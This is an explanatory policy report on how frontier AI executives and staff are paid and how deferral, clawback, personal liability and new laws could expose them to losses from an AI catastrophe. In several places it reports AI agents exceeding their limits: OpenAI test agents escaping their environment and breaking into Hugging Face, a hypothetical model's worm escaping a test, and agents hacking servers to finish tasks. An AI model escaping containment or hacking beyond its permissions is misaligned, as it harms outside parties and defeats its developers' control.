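# Personal exposure of AI executives and staff to losses from an AI catastrophe

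## The problem and the five tools

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of their executives and staff own shares in these companies, so they grow richer as the models succeed. If a model causes a disaster, most of the loss falls on people with no stake in the company. Personal exposure is what an executive or employee stands to lose in that event, which could be money, a career or, in the extreme case, liberty. Various proposals would increase this exposure, mostly by using tools that regulators already apply to bankers.

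Some insiders share the worry about incentives. In June 2024 a group made up mostly of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signers wrote of "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and doubted that special forms of corporate governance would be enough to change them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted this passage in its analysis of an AI safety bill.

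California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a legal threshold for a catastrophe. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The law's full text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed materially in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.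 Lost share value does not count as property damage, so a crash in the developer's own stock, however large, is not a catastrophe under the law.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, instead sets the threshold at 100 deaths or 500 substantial injuries, and it counts harms that add up over twelve months rather than requiring a single incident. In this report, a catastrophe is an event at or above the SB 53 threshold. Such events range from a $1 billion accident to something thousands of times worse, and an argument that works at one end of that range often fails at the other.

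### How limited liability splits gains from losses

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they put into a company. If the company owes more than it has, it goes bankrupt, and the people it owes, including anyone it has injured, are not paid in full.

Suppose a manager holds $10 million in shares of a company worth $1 billion. The company's model does $50 billion of harm to outsiders, a court orders the company to pay for all of it, and the company hands over everything it has.

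| Party | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| The manager | $10 million |
| All other shareholders | $990 million |
| The victims, after compensation | $49 billion |

The manager bears one five-thousandth of the harm. The victims would probably recover less than the table suggests, because much of an AI company's market value lies in expected profits and in staff who can leave, and a bankruptcy court can't turn either into cash.

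Suppose a rushed release would add $200 million to the company's value, with a 1 percent chance of the catastrophe. Even if the whole $200 million counts as a benefit to society, society expects to gain $198 million and lose $500 million. The manager owns 1 percent of the company, so she expects to gain $1.98 million and lose $100,000. She therefore has a strong financial reason to approve a release that is a bad bet for society as a whole.

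Economists call harm of this kind an externality, a cost that lands on third parties outside a transaction. The law professor Gabriel Weil applies the term to the training and deployment of advanced AI in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Hansmann and Kraakman's *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) analyzes the general problem using a company with one owner and a risk of damages larger than the company's value. (A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can sue.) The owner spends too little on precautions. She may also find the company worth owning even when it does society more harm than good, so too much money flows into dangerous industries. Borrowing makes this worse because secured lenders collect before injured people do, which leaves less for the victims. Owners can also take their money out before the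 claims arrive. Similarly, the manager in the example could sell her shares a month before the disaster and lose nothing.

Defenders of limited liability reply that the problem is small because companies seldom leave their victims unpaid. That may well be right for ordinary accidents, but it offers little reassurance when the harm is fifty times the value of the company. Some evidence also suggests that companies respond to the incentive limited liability creates. Hansmann and Kraakman report that after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors transport its crude oil to insulate itself from liability. Businesses have also operated without limited liability. England made it generally available only after 1855, and California held shareholders liable for their proportionate share of company debts from 1849 until 1931, apparently without crippling its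 industry.

### From the company to the person

Limited liability protects people as shareholders. A separate rule protects them as managers, and it would still do so if limited liability disappeared tomorrow.

A company is a separate legal person, so if it carelessly releases a dangerous model, its victims can sue it under existing law. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give the example of researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They think it plausible that the developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, but add that damages cannot make a company careful about harms larger than its own resources. In the worm case, individual people also designed the test, approved it and set the deadline. The law makes an employer liable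 when an employee injures a stranger in the course of work, but it does not automatically make whoever made a decision liable when the company is.

In the South Carolina case *Hunt v. Rabon*, the court quoted the standard rule that an officer is not liable for the company's torts "merely because of his office", but only for those he took part in, authorized or directed. The court in *Morgan v. Eaton's Dude Ranch* added that an officer can also be liable for negligently failing to learn of the wrong and prevent it. So managers have no immunity. Taylor English's *Can C-Suite Members Be Personally Liable for Corporate Torts*, a law firm's note, describes a California case in which a subcontractor's president had to answer personally for defective concrete because he had directed the work and knew of the defects. An AI executive who read a failed safety test and personally ordered the release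 would be in a roughly similar position. An executive who set a launch date and left the testing to others would be much harder to hold liable.

Criminal law sometimes goes further and holds senior officers liable for what their employees did. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites two cases in which the Supreme Court upheld such convictions, *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975). An officer could be convicted without having known of the act, but had a defence if he could show that he was powerless to prevent it.

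Even a manager who loses in court may not bear the loss herself. Indemnification is a company's promise to pay its managers' legal costs and, where the law allows, their damages. Directors' and officers' insurance, which the company buys, covers claims made against its managers personally. Both make sense, because few people would take a job in which one lawsuit could cost them their house. But both also shift the manager's loss back to the company. If a court orders the manager in the example to pay $5 million and her company reimburses her, she loses only $50,000, through her 1 percent shareholding.

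A law that closes this route is hard to draft. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would impose strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) on people who control a developer through day-to-day managerial authority, but not on passive investors or board members without that authority. It would also void any contract under which someone "other than a frontier AI developer" covers a developer's liability. That wording seems to let a developer indemnify its own executives.

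### Five tools

Deferral means holding back, for a set number of years, pay that has already been awarded. A head of research whose employer awards her $4 million in shares after a model launch in 2026 might receive them in 2030. Deferral differs from ordinary vesting, in which promised shares become the employee's own, usually for little more than staying in the job. Deferral doesn't take away any pay by itself, but it holds the shares where they can still be cancelled and stops her from selling them before problems appear.

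Under malus, an employer cancels or reduces pay that it has awarded but not yet handed over. For example, a board might cancel half of the shares an executive is due to receive after learning that she approved a model that had failed a containment test. In *Remuneration* (2025), the UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, expects banks to consider such cuts for staff who should have noticed a failure and senior people whose role makes them indirectly responsible, including those who set the firm's culture, as well as for the people directly at fault.

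In a clawback, the company takes back pay it has already handed over. In 2031, a year after the shares reached her, the company demands their return because an inquiry has found that she hid test results. This differs in practice from malus because the company has to recover money that she may have spent, rather than just keep what it still holds. People often use the two terms interchangeably.

Personal liability of senior managers means that a court or regulator can penalise an individual for failures in an area she ran. For example, a regulator might fine the executive in charge of securing a model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) if thieves copy them through a weakness she knew about. The best-known version is the UK's senior managers regime, under which named people at financial firms answer to regulators for specified areas. Harm can surface long after a decision,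 when someone else may control the company. LoPucki proposes in *Against Limited Liability* that whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act should pay, not whoever controls it when the harm occurs.

A posted bond is money or a guarantee that someone puts up in advance and forfeits if a specified harm or breach occurs. For example, a chief executive might deposit $20 million of her own money with a state agency before a training run and lose it if the model escapes the company's control. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, but these put outside investors' money at risk rather than the managers'.

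| Tool | Trigger | Who decides | Most the person can lose | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deferral | None; pay arrives when the period ends | Employer, within any legal minimum | Any fall in the value of the withheld shares | At least four years for senior UK bankers |
| Malus | Misconduct, serious error or failed risk management | Employer's board or pay committee | Pay still withheld | Until the pay is handed over |
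| Clawback | Much the same, often discovered later | Employer, then a court if the person refuses | Pay already received under the award | At least seven years for senior UK bankers, up to ten during an investigation |
| Personal liability | Breach of a legal duty, sometimes only if harm follows | Court or regulator | Personal wealth, career, liberty if the breach is a crime | Until the legal time limit, even after the person leaves |
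| Posted bond | The harm or breach named in its terms | Whoever holds the bond, under those terms | The sum lodged | Until the agreed release date |

The pay tools spread in banking after the 2008 crisis because bankers had been able to collect and keep cash bonuses on a year's profit from loans that went bad three years later. Regulators wanted pay to stay at risk for about as long as the loans did. CMS Law-Now (2015) reports that both UK financial regulators settled on a seven-year clawback period, extendable to ten years while proceedings were under way. The present rules also require banks to defer at least 40 percent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60 percent of anything above that. On a £2 million bonus, that comes to £1.068 million.

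Bank pay rules allow pay cuts for a serious failure of risk management even when the bank has lost nothing. This matters a good deal for AI because liability for damages has little effect when the victim prefers not to claim. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Slabe notes that Hugging Face did not sue and formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. A board with a malus clause could have cut pay over the break-in without waiting for a lawsuit.

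### Pricing, care and answerability

These tools could serve three quite different aims, and proposals tend to blur them.

The most ambitious is to price the risk, which means making an individual's expected loss rise and fall by the same amount as society's when her choices change the risk. If a choice changes the probability of catastrophe by Δp, society's expected loss changes by Δp × H, where H is the total harm, and hers changes by Δp × L, where L is what she would personally lose. The two changes match only if L equals H. In the example, H is $50 billion and L is $10 million. A precaution that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent is therefore worth $250 million to society but only $50,000 to the manager, so she will skip it if it costs her $100,000 in delayed share gains.

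No manager could pay for a $50 billion loss, so in a catastrophe of that size every manager is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages and so undeterred by the part she cannot pay. Hansmann and Kraakman doubted that making managers pay a company's whole uninsured loss would work well even for smaller losses. They thought some managers would overspend on safety or, more likely, resign. If the possible loss far exceeded their personal wealth, others might accept a very high salary to run extreme risks, knowing that they could never pay the damages.

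A weaker aim is care, which means getting people to take more precautions than they otherwise would, without trying to match the penalty to the harm. Modest sums can achieve this when the precaution is cheap. Suppose a safety test costs the manager $100,000 in delayed share gains, and if she skips it, there is a one-in-ten chance that her employer finds out and cancels $2 million of her deferred pay. Her expected penalty for skipping the test is $200,000, so she runs it. But that penalty would not stop her from approving the rushed release described earlier, which is worth $1.88 million to her after allowing for the chance of disaster.

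Bank regulators mostly make this second kind of claim. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes its pay rules as aligning employees with "the longer-term interests of the business". A manager whose interests perfectly match those of a $1 billion company still has no financial reason to care about the $49 billion the company cannot pay. According to JD Supra's *Removal of the Bankers' Bonus Cap*, a legal commentary on the UK rules, deferral, malus and clawback are meant to discourage excessive risk-taking and ensure accountability.

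The third aim is accountability, or more exactly answerability. After the event, an identifiable person has to explain what she decided and accept a sanction if the explanation is bad. Slabe argues that damages only move money between two parties, while a criminal conviction marks conduct as wrong. His proposal targets companies, but the reasoning also applies to individuals. Answerability can be worth having even if the prospect of it never changes a decision, because an inquiry establishes who knew what and a licensing body can keep the person out of similar jobs. An executive who signs a statement that a model passed its containment tests can be made to answer for that signature whether the model did $1 billion of harm or $50 billion.

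## How AI executives and staff are paid

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. It contains the fullest account yet of how a frontier AI developer pays its leaders. Financial Express (2026) took these figures for 2025 from the filing.

| | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Daniela Amodei, president | Krishna Rao, chief financial officer |
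| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salary | $654,167 | $654,167 | $706,250 |
| Restricted stock units | $9.26 million | $9.26 million | None |
| Stock options | $4.03 million | $4.03 million | None |
| Other | $4.01 million | $2.46 million | $14,000 |
| Total | $17.96 million | $16.41 million | $720,250 |

A restricted stock unit is a promise of one share at a later date, and an option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. Most of the "other" pay was for personal security and a share buyback. Rao's total is misleadingly low because he received his big award, 14 million options at $1.30 each, when he joined in 2024. Those options would be worth about $1.1 billion at the price at which Anthropic later sold shares to the public.

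The Amodeis' 2025 stock units depended on Anthropic completing the registration of its public offering and on each executive staying at the company. One-twelfth were due in February 2026 and the rest follow quarterly, so the last instalment would come in late 2028 if the instalments are equal. None of the conditions that Financial Express lists relates to safety.

### What the founders own

The seven founders' annual pay is small compared with the value of the shares they already hold. Dario Amodei had 240,637,980 shares before the listing, and the other six had similar numbers, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026), and trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At that price, Amodei's holding was worth about $20 billion, roughly 1,100 times his 2025 pay.

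Through malus, a board could cancel only his unvested awards. Since June 2025 Anthropic has granted him about 4.6 million stock units, plus 1.4 million options in February 2026 at $17.66 each. Even if none of these had vested by the listing, they would have been worth about $478 million at the offer price, or 2.4 percent of what he held. So the pay tools that regulators designed for bankers would take little of an AI founder's fortune unless they also covered shares he acquired years ago. They would have much more effect on someone like Rao, or on a research manager whose wealth is mostly unvested stock.

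Changes in share price can affect a founder's wealth far more than a pay committee's decisions. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $82.79 on 25 November. Amodei's remaining stake lost about $3.4 billion on paper in less than a week, though there had been no accident.

A stake that large should already make a founder careful to some extent, because Anthropic is much richer than the $1 billion company in the earlier example. UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's funds after the listing at nearly $230 billion, though $70.7 billion of computing and infrastructure bills fall due within a year. The same rushed release would offer Anthropic a $200 million gain and a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion in harm. Amodei owns about 1.3 percent of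 the company, counting all the shares it has promised to issue. If courts made Anthropic pay for the whole harm, his share of the expected gain would be $2.6 million and his share of the expected loss would be $6.5 million, so he would be better off refusing the release.

That calculation is fairly encouraging, but it holds only if the victims sue, win and collect. It also fails if the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Mint reports that Anthropic told investors it might be unable to insure against a catastrophic AI incident.

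### Selling shares and keeping control

Owning shares gives a founder a financial reason to be careful, but Anthropic's founders can sell nearly all of theirs without giving up control. Together they hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and any four of the seven can decide how to cast those votes. Mint (2026) reports that each founder can sell or give away 98 percent of the stock they held at the listing before losing a say in that decision. Amodei's remaining 2 percent would be worth about $400 million at the offer price, which is less than 0.03 percent of the $1.5 trillion company he could still help to run.

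A founder who sells shares has less to lose if his future decisions cause a disaster, but also less to gain from haste. For decisions he has already made, the sale only protects him from losses. If a released model has an undiscovered flaw, the share price already includes the profits investors expect from the model, so the founder collects his part of those profits and the buyer takes the later loss.

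The founders have so far sold little of their stock. Each planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering, roughly 1.4 percent of his or her holding, for about $250 million at an assumed price of $74 a share. At the final price of $83, each received about $280 million before costs.

The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, but the pledges are voluntary and they can withdraw them. Keeping a pledge may not make a founder more careful. Suppose the manager in the earlier example, who stood to gain $1.88 million on balance from the rushed release, had promised 80 percent of her shares to charity. Her own net gain would fall to $376,000, so if she cared only about her own money, she would still approve the release. However, a smaller penalty would now stop her, such as an expected loss of $400,000. If she cared about the charity as much as about herself, the pledge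 would not change her incentives.

Ordinary staff at Anthropic will also get a small say through a class of employee shares that, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, thezvi, vote only on special matters and have no claim on profits. Anthropic will allot these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity, so this influence does not depend on how much stock they keep for themselves.

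Most of the founders' stock is currently under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after a listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that the founders cannot sell until just after the results for the third quarter of 2027 or until 365 days after the date of the prospectus, whichever comes first. They may transfer up to 29 percent of the covered shares earlier, from about May 2027. A lock-up resembles deferred pay in that the owner has to wait, but its purpose is to keep heavy selling from depressing the price, and it doesn't allow anyone to cancel the shares if a model fails a containment test.

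Other employees can sell sooner. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results. After that, most of them must use trading plans that set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is extending the wait to 60 days for many employees. A researcher who sees an alarming test result therefore can't sell right away, but a plan she made months earlier will still sell her shares, whatever she has learned since.

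Anthropic's staff had chances to sell shares well before the listing. In a 2025 buyback, people with at least two years at the company could sell up to 20 percent of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The Amodeis each received $1.15 million in compensation from a buyback in June 2025. For an early employee, $2 million in cash may well matter more than the next $20 million in shares, and a later accident at the company cannot reduce the cash.

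Under a rule described in the prospectus, Anthropic preserves its executives' exposure by forbidding them to hedge or pledge their shares. Hedging means buying a contract that pays out if the share price falls, so an executive who hedged could hold $100 million of stock and lose almost nothing in a crash. Pledging means using shares as security for a loan, which lets the owner raise cash without selling them.

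In October 2026 Anthropic also reduced what the Amodeis would lose if it dismissed them. Either of them, if dismissed without cause, would receive 24 months of salary, about $2.8 million at the current rate, and 12 more months of vesting on time-based awards. US employment contracts usually define "cause" narrowly, around crimes, fraud and deliberate misconduct. Under such a definition, an executive dismissed for poor judgment about a dangerous release would receive the full severance package.

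### Why an AI accident would not trigger a clawback

Anthropic has a clawback policy, but it applies only after a financial restatement, a company's correction of accounts it has already published. US law requires this kind of policy. Congress mandated it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 10D-1 to implement it in 2022, and Nasdaq put the requirement in its Listing Rule 5608.

Under Rule 10D-1, a listed company must recover pay from its current and former executive officers when it restates its accounts because of a material error. Executive officers include the president, the heads of finance and accounting, and anyone else who makes policy for the company. The rule covers only pay that depended on a financial measure, such as revenue, profit or the share price, during the three financial years before the company had to restate. The company must recover the difference between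 what it paid and what the executive would have received under the correct figures, even if the executive did nothing wrong. It may not indemnify the executive against the loss or pay for insurance that covers it.

Suppose a listed AI developer pays its finance chief a $3 million bonus because it reported $50 billion in revenue. Two years later it finds that the correct figure was $45 billion, which would have earned her only $2 million. Under the rule, she must return $1 million, even if a subordinate made the mistake and she has since retired. If the revenue figure had been right, but one of the company's models had done $50 billion of harm in the same year, she would return nothing under the rule, because the accounts contained no error. A disaster lowers the company's future profits and may force it to record a huge liability, but recording a new loss doesn't correct an error in earlier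 accounts.

An accident could lead to a clawback indirectly. If a company knew it owed damages for an accident and left them out of its accounts, it might later have to restate those accounts, and executives would then repay only the part of their pay that was based on the wrong numbers. Because the rule applies to accounting errors rather than accidents, an executive who released a dangerous model and recorded the damages promptly would keep all of their pay.

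The rule would also recover little from the Amodeis after an ordinary accounting scandal. The SEC excluded awards that vest only because an employee stayed for a set period, and awards that depend on goals unrelated to the company's financial results. The Amodeis' 2025 stock units depended on time and on the public offering, so they appear to be excluded. The rule also covers only pay that executives receive while the company's shares are listed.

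An older law, Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, covers more of executives' gains from stock. If a company restates its accounts because of misconduct, its chief executive and finance chief must repay bonuses, equity pay and profits from selling shares received in the twelve months after the faulty accounts came out. For an AI founder, profits from selling shares would be much larger than a bonus, but this law too requires an accounting restatement.

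Companies are free to write broader policies, and Microsoft has tied some pay to security. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems, and a federal review board later blamed the company's security culture. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a House committee in June 2024 that security would determine one-third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses. Microsoft's 2024 proxy statement shows that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus, and that he received $5.2 million instead of the roughly $10.7 million the formula would have given him. A board can therefore cut pay over a security failure even if the company has not restated its accounts, at least when the executive asks for the cut. Nadella's total pay for the year still rose by more than 60 percent, to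 $79.1 million, mostly because of stock awards.

### OpenAI's shares and Altman's lack of them

OpenAI has paid its staff even more heavily in stock. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, for about 4,000 employees. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic's buybacks and staff sales while it was private also came to billions of dollars, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026), relaying The Information, describes them as smaller than OpenAI's.

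Also in December 2025, OpenAI dropped its vesting cliff, the minimum time a new employee must stay before any stock vests. A one-year cliff is common in technology companies, and Rao's options at Anthropic had one. OpenAI had already shortened its own to six months. According to the Journal, Fidji Simo, who runs the company's applications business, told staff that the change would let new employees take risks without fear of being dismissed before their first shares vested. A researcher who resigns over safety in her fifth month now keeps five months' worth of stock, which she would have lost under the six-month cliff.

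Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is an unusual case. He told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and he received none when it restructured in October 2025. A board can't cancel shares that an executive does not own, so on those facts malus and deferral would have had almost no effect on him. Personal liability or a posted bond could still have cost him money, since he is wealthy from other investments. His example also suggests that share ownership alone does not explain why AI companies hurry. Status, rivalry and belief in the technology also make them hurry, and pay rules do not affect those motives.

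### When pay at risk keeps people quiet

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their profit participation units, including those that had vested. These units were a form of equity that entitled employees to part of the company's profits. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the arrangement in May 2024 and reported that the exit papers also contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or admit that the promise existed.

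Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement OpenAI gave departing staff, and later wrote that the equity he expected to give up by refusing made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

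OpenAI had other ways to pressure departing employees. In two cases that Piper reviewed, it gave them seven days to sign long and complex documents. It also controlled who could take part in its share sales, which were practically the only way to turn equity into cash because the company was private. An employee could therefore keep her units but be unable to sell them, and that prospect could have deterred her from giving an interview even if OpenAI never cancelled any equity.

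The day after Piper's first article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published incorporation papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company wide powers to cancel equity. OpenAI removed the clause, told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. The next month Kokotajlo signed the "Right to Warn" letter, calling on AI companies not to withhold vested financial benefits from people who raise concerns about risk.

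OpenAI is not known to have carried out its threat to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign non-disparagement agreements, but the threat seems to have worked. People signed, and because the agreements also barred them from mentioning the agreements, outsiders couldn't tell that their silence was required by contract. The arrangement came to light because Kokotajlo refused to sign. No one knows how many others had something to say about safety but kept quiet to protect their equity.

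Ordinary vesting terms can also create this pressure. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Unvested stock normally lapses when an employee leaves, so his departure was expensive. Unlike in Kokotajlo's case, the loss came from leaving and would have been the same if he had said nothing. But an employee who believes that she must resign before she can speak freely still faces that loss.

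Unvested stock can discourage staff from warning the public, an incentive problem similar to the one that makes managers rush. Suppose a researcher has $3 million of unvested stock and believes that a public warning would lower the chance of a $50 billion catastrophe by one in ten thousand. The warning is worth $5 million to society, but she would lose $3 million if she had to leave and would get almost none of the benefit. She therefore has a financial reason to stay and say nothing. Longer deferral would make this worse if she had to stay in the job to receive the money, because more of it would be outstanding at any time.

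Evidence from other industries suggests that giving employees stock can discourage them from reporting misconduct. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that US companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees while misreporting their accounts, and that the misreporting companies that granted more were less likely to face allegations from whistleblowers. The study can't show that the options kept employees quiet, since a company in trouble may grant options for other reasons, such as a shortage of cash. The effect might also be weaker for AI staff who stay in their jobs, because exposing accounting fraud lowers the share price almost at once, while a warning about AI risk might move it much less.

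Malus, the reduction of deferred pay before it is paid out, could give staff another reason to stay silent about near misses. An engineer who discovers that her team's mistake nearly let a model escape would have to choose between reporting it and protecting her bonus. If she reports it, her conduct will be judged by the same employer that her report embarrasses. A board that wants to hear about near misses would therefore have to make a credible promise that early reporting protects a person's pay.

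US law offers whistleblowers some protection. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the agency to investigate OpenAI's agreements. But an employee who thinks a model is dangerous may have no breach of securities law to report, and the rule does not cover interviews with journalists.

Much of the danger in putting pay at risk comes from making it depend on staying in the job and letting management alone decide who loses it. Neither feature is necessary. An employer could let former employees receive their deferred shares on the original dates, cancel the shares only for listed kinds of misconduct, and have an outside body hear disputes. Under those terms, Kokotajlo could have left and spoken without risking his savings. An executive who hid a failed test would still lose her deferred shares.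 A simpler remedy for people who evaluate risk is to pay them in cash.

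## Proposals and laws that reach individuals at AI developers

No law requires an AI developer to pay its risk evaluators in cash, and lawmakers have barely regulated pay in the industry. The laws written specifically for frontier AI impose fines on companies. Individuals at those companies face more legal risk from older, general laws, and two bills announced in autumn 2026 would add possible prison sentences.

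### What current law can do to a person

The main laws covering frontier developers include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (effective 1 January 2027), and the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | Who pays | Maximum fine | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million per violation | Missing or false safety disclosures, unreported incidents, or a breach of the company's own safety framework |
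| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Much the same |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intentional or negligent breach of a provider's duties |

None of these fines requires a catastrophe. California, for example, can fine a developer for failing to report an incident that hurt nobody. But only the company pays them. The EU Act's definition of a "provider" can include an individual, though only one who develops a model and puts it on the market under their own name. Anthropic is the provider of Claude, and Dario Amodei doesn't become a provider by running the company.

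A fine on a company still costs executives who own shares in it, but not those who own none. If California fined Anthropic $1 million, Amodei would lose about $13,000 through his stake of about 1.3 percent. The maximum European fine for a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would be $1.5 billion, and a founder with the same stake would lose about $20 million.

Under China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, regulators can fine the managers and staff directly responsible for a serious breach up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) each and temporarily bar them from senior posts. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China fined Didi, a ride-hailing company, 8.026 billion yuan for breaking data and network security laws. It also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. Violations of China's 2023 rules for generative AI services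 are punished under the same set of laws, so the head of a Chinese AI developer could face a similar fine. Since January 2026, an amended Cybersecurity Law has also allowed fines of up to 1 million yuan on responsible individuals when a network operator neglects its security duties and vital infrastructure loses its main functions as a result. These fines are tiny relative to a founder's wealth, so the ban on holding a senior post is probably the larger threat.

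The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 reaches individuals more narrowly. Ofcom, the regulator, can require an online service to name a senior manager responsible for answering Ofcom's requests for information. That manager commits an offence if the company fails to comply and she did not take all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. The Act covers some AI chatbots, including ones that search the web, but it deals with illegal content and children's safety, not catastrophes.

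American prosecutors have used general criminal law against a technology executive who hid a security failure. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the company's security chief, concealed the theft from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency already investigating Uber's security. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstruction and of concealing a felony, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The charges were for concealing the breach rather than for failing to prevent it, so he could have avoided them by reporting it promptly.

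The FTC can also put an individual under a civil order. After a breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, it alleged that the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, had known about the security problems and failed to fix them. Its 2023 order applies to him personally and requires him to set up a security programme at any other company he runs that collects data on more than 25,000 people. The order costs him little money, but it publicly links him to the failure when he moves to his next job.

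In a similar move, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright. The article lists demands for court orders but none for Altman's money. Florida wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, and from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable. A court that made such an order against Altman as well as the company could punish him for contempt if he disobeyed.

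### Why hacking law fits AI agents badly

Prosecutors investigating the break-in at Hugging Face would naturally turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It applies to individuals as well as companies, and it allows a victim with at least $5,000 in losses to sue. But the law firm Dickinson Wright points out that laws of this kind generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to show when a company did not know its agent was breaking in.

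The difficulty is that a prosecutor usually has to prove both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, as Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, explains. If an AI agent hacks a server because that is the quickest way to finish its task, the agent performed the act, and perhaps no human had the required state of mind. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking law in such cases, because legislators wrote that standard for human offenders. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

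Civil liability is easier to establish because negligence doesn't require intent. At a congressional panel in October 2026, the former FTC official Aaron Rieke told companies that lawyers would be "coming for your company", not for the model (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). Lawsuits against the company are the likely outcome under existing law, and they leave the people who run it mostly unaffected.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

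Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would change what a prosecutor has to prove. As MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes the bill, it creates two kinds of liability:

- An operator would be liable under the hacking law for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
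- A developer would be liable, in both criminal and civil law, for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.

The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences. A developer would presumably argue that its safeguards were reasonable, or that it had no reason to expect that the agent could hack.

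Murphy said the bill would make AI bosses "develop responsibly or face prison time" for the harm their products do, MeriTalk reports. Before the announcement, MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported a more modest description from Hawley, who spoke of letting prosecutors charge companies and users, and of higher criminal penalties. A company can't go to prison, so Murphy's claim depends on what a prosecutor could prove about a particular person.

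Federal courts convict a company much more readily than its chief executive.

| | The company | The chief executive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct | What any employee did or failed to do on the job, at least partly to benefit the company | What she did herself, ordered or helped with, or failed to do when the law required it of her |
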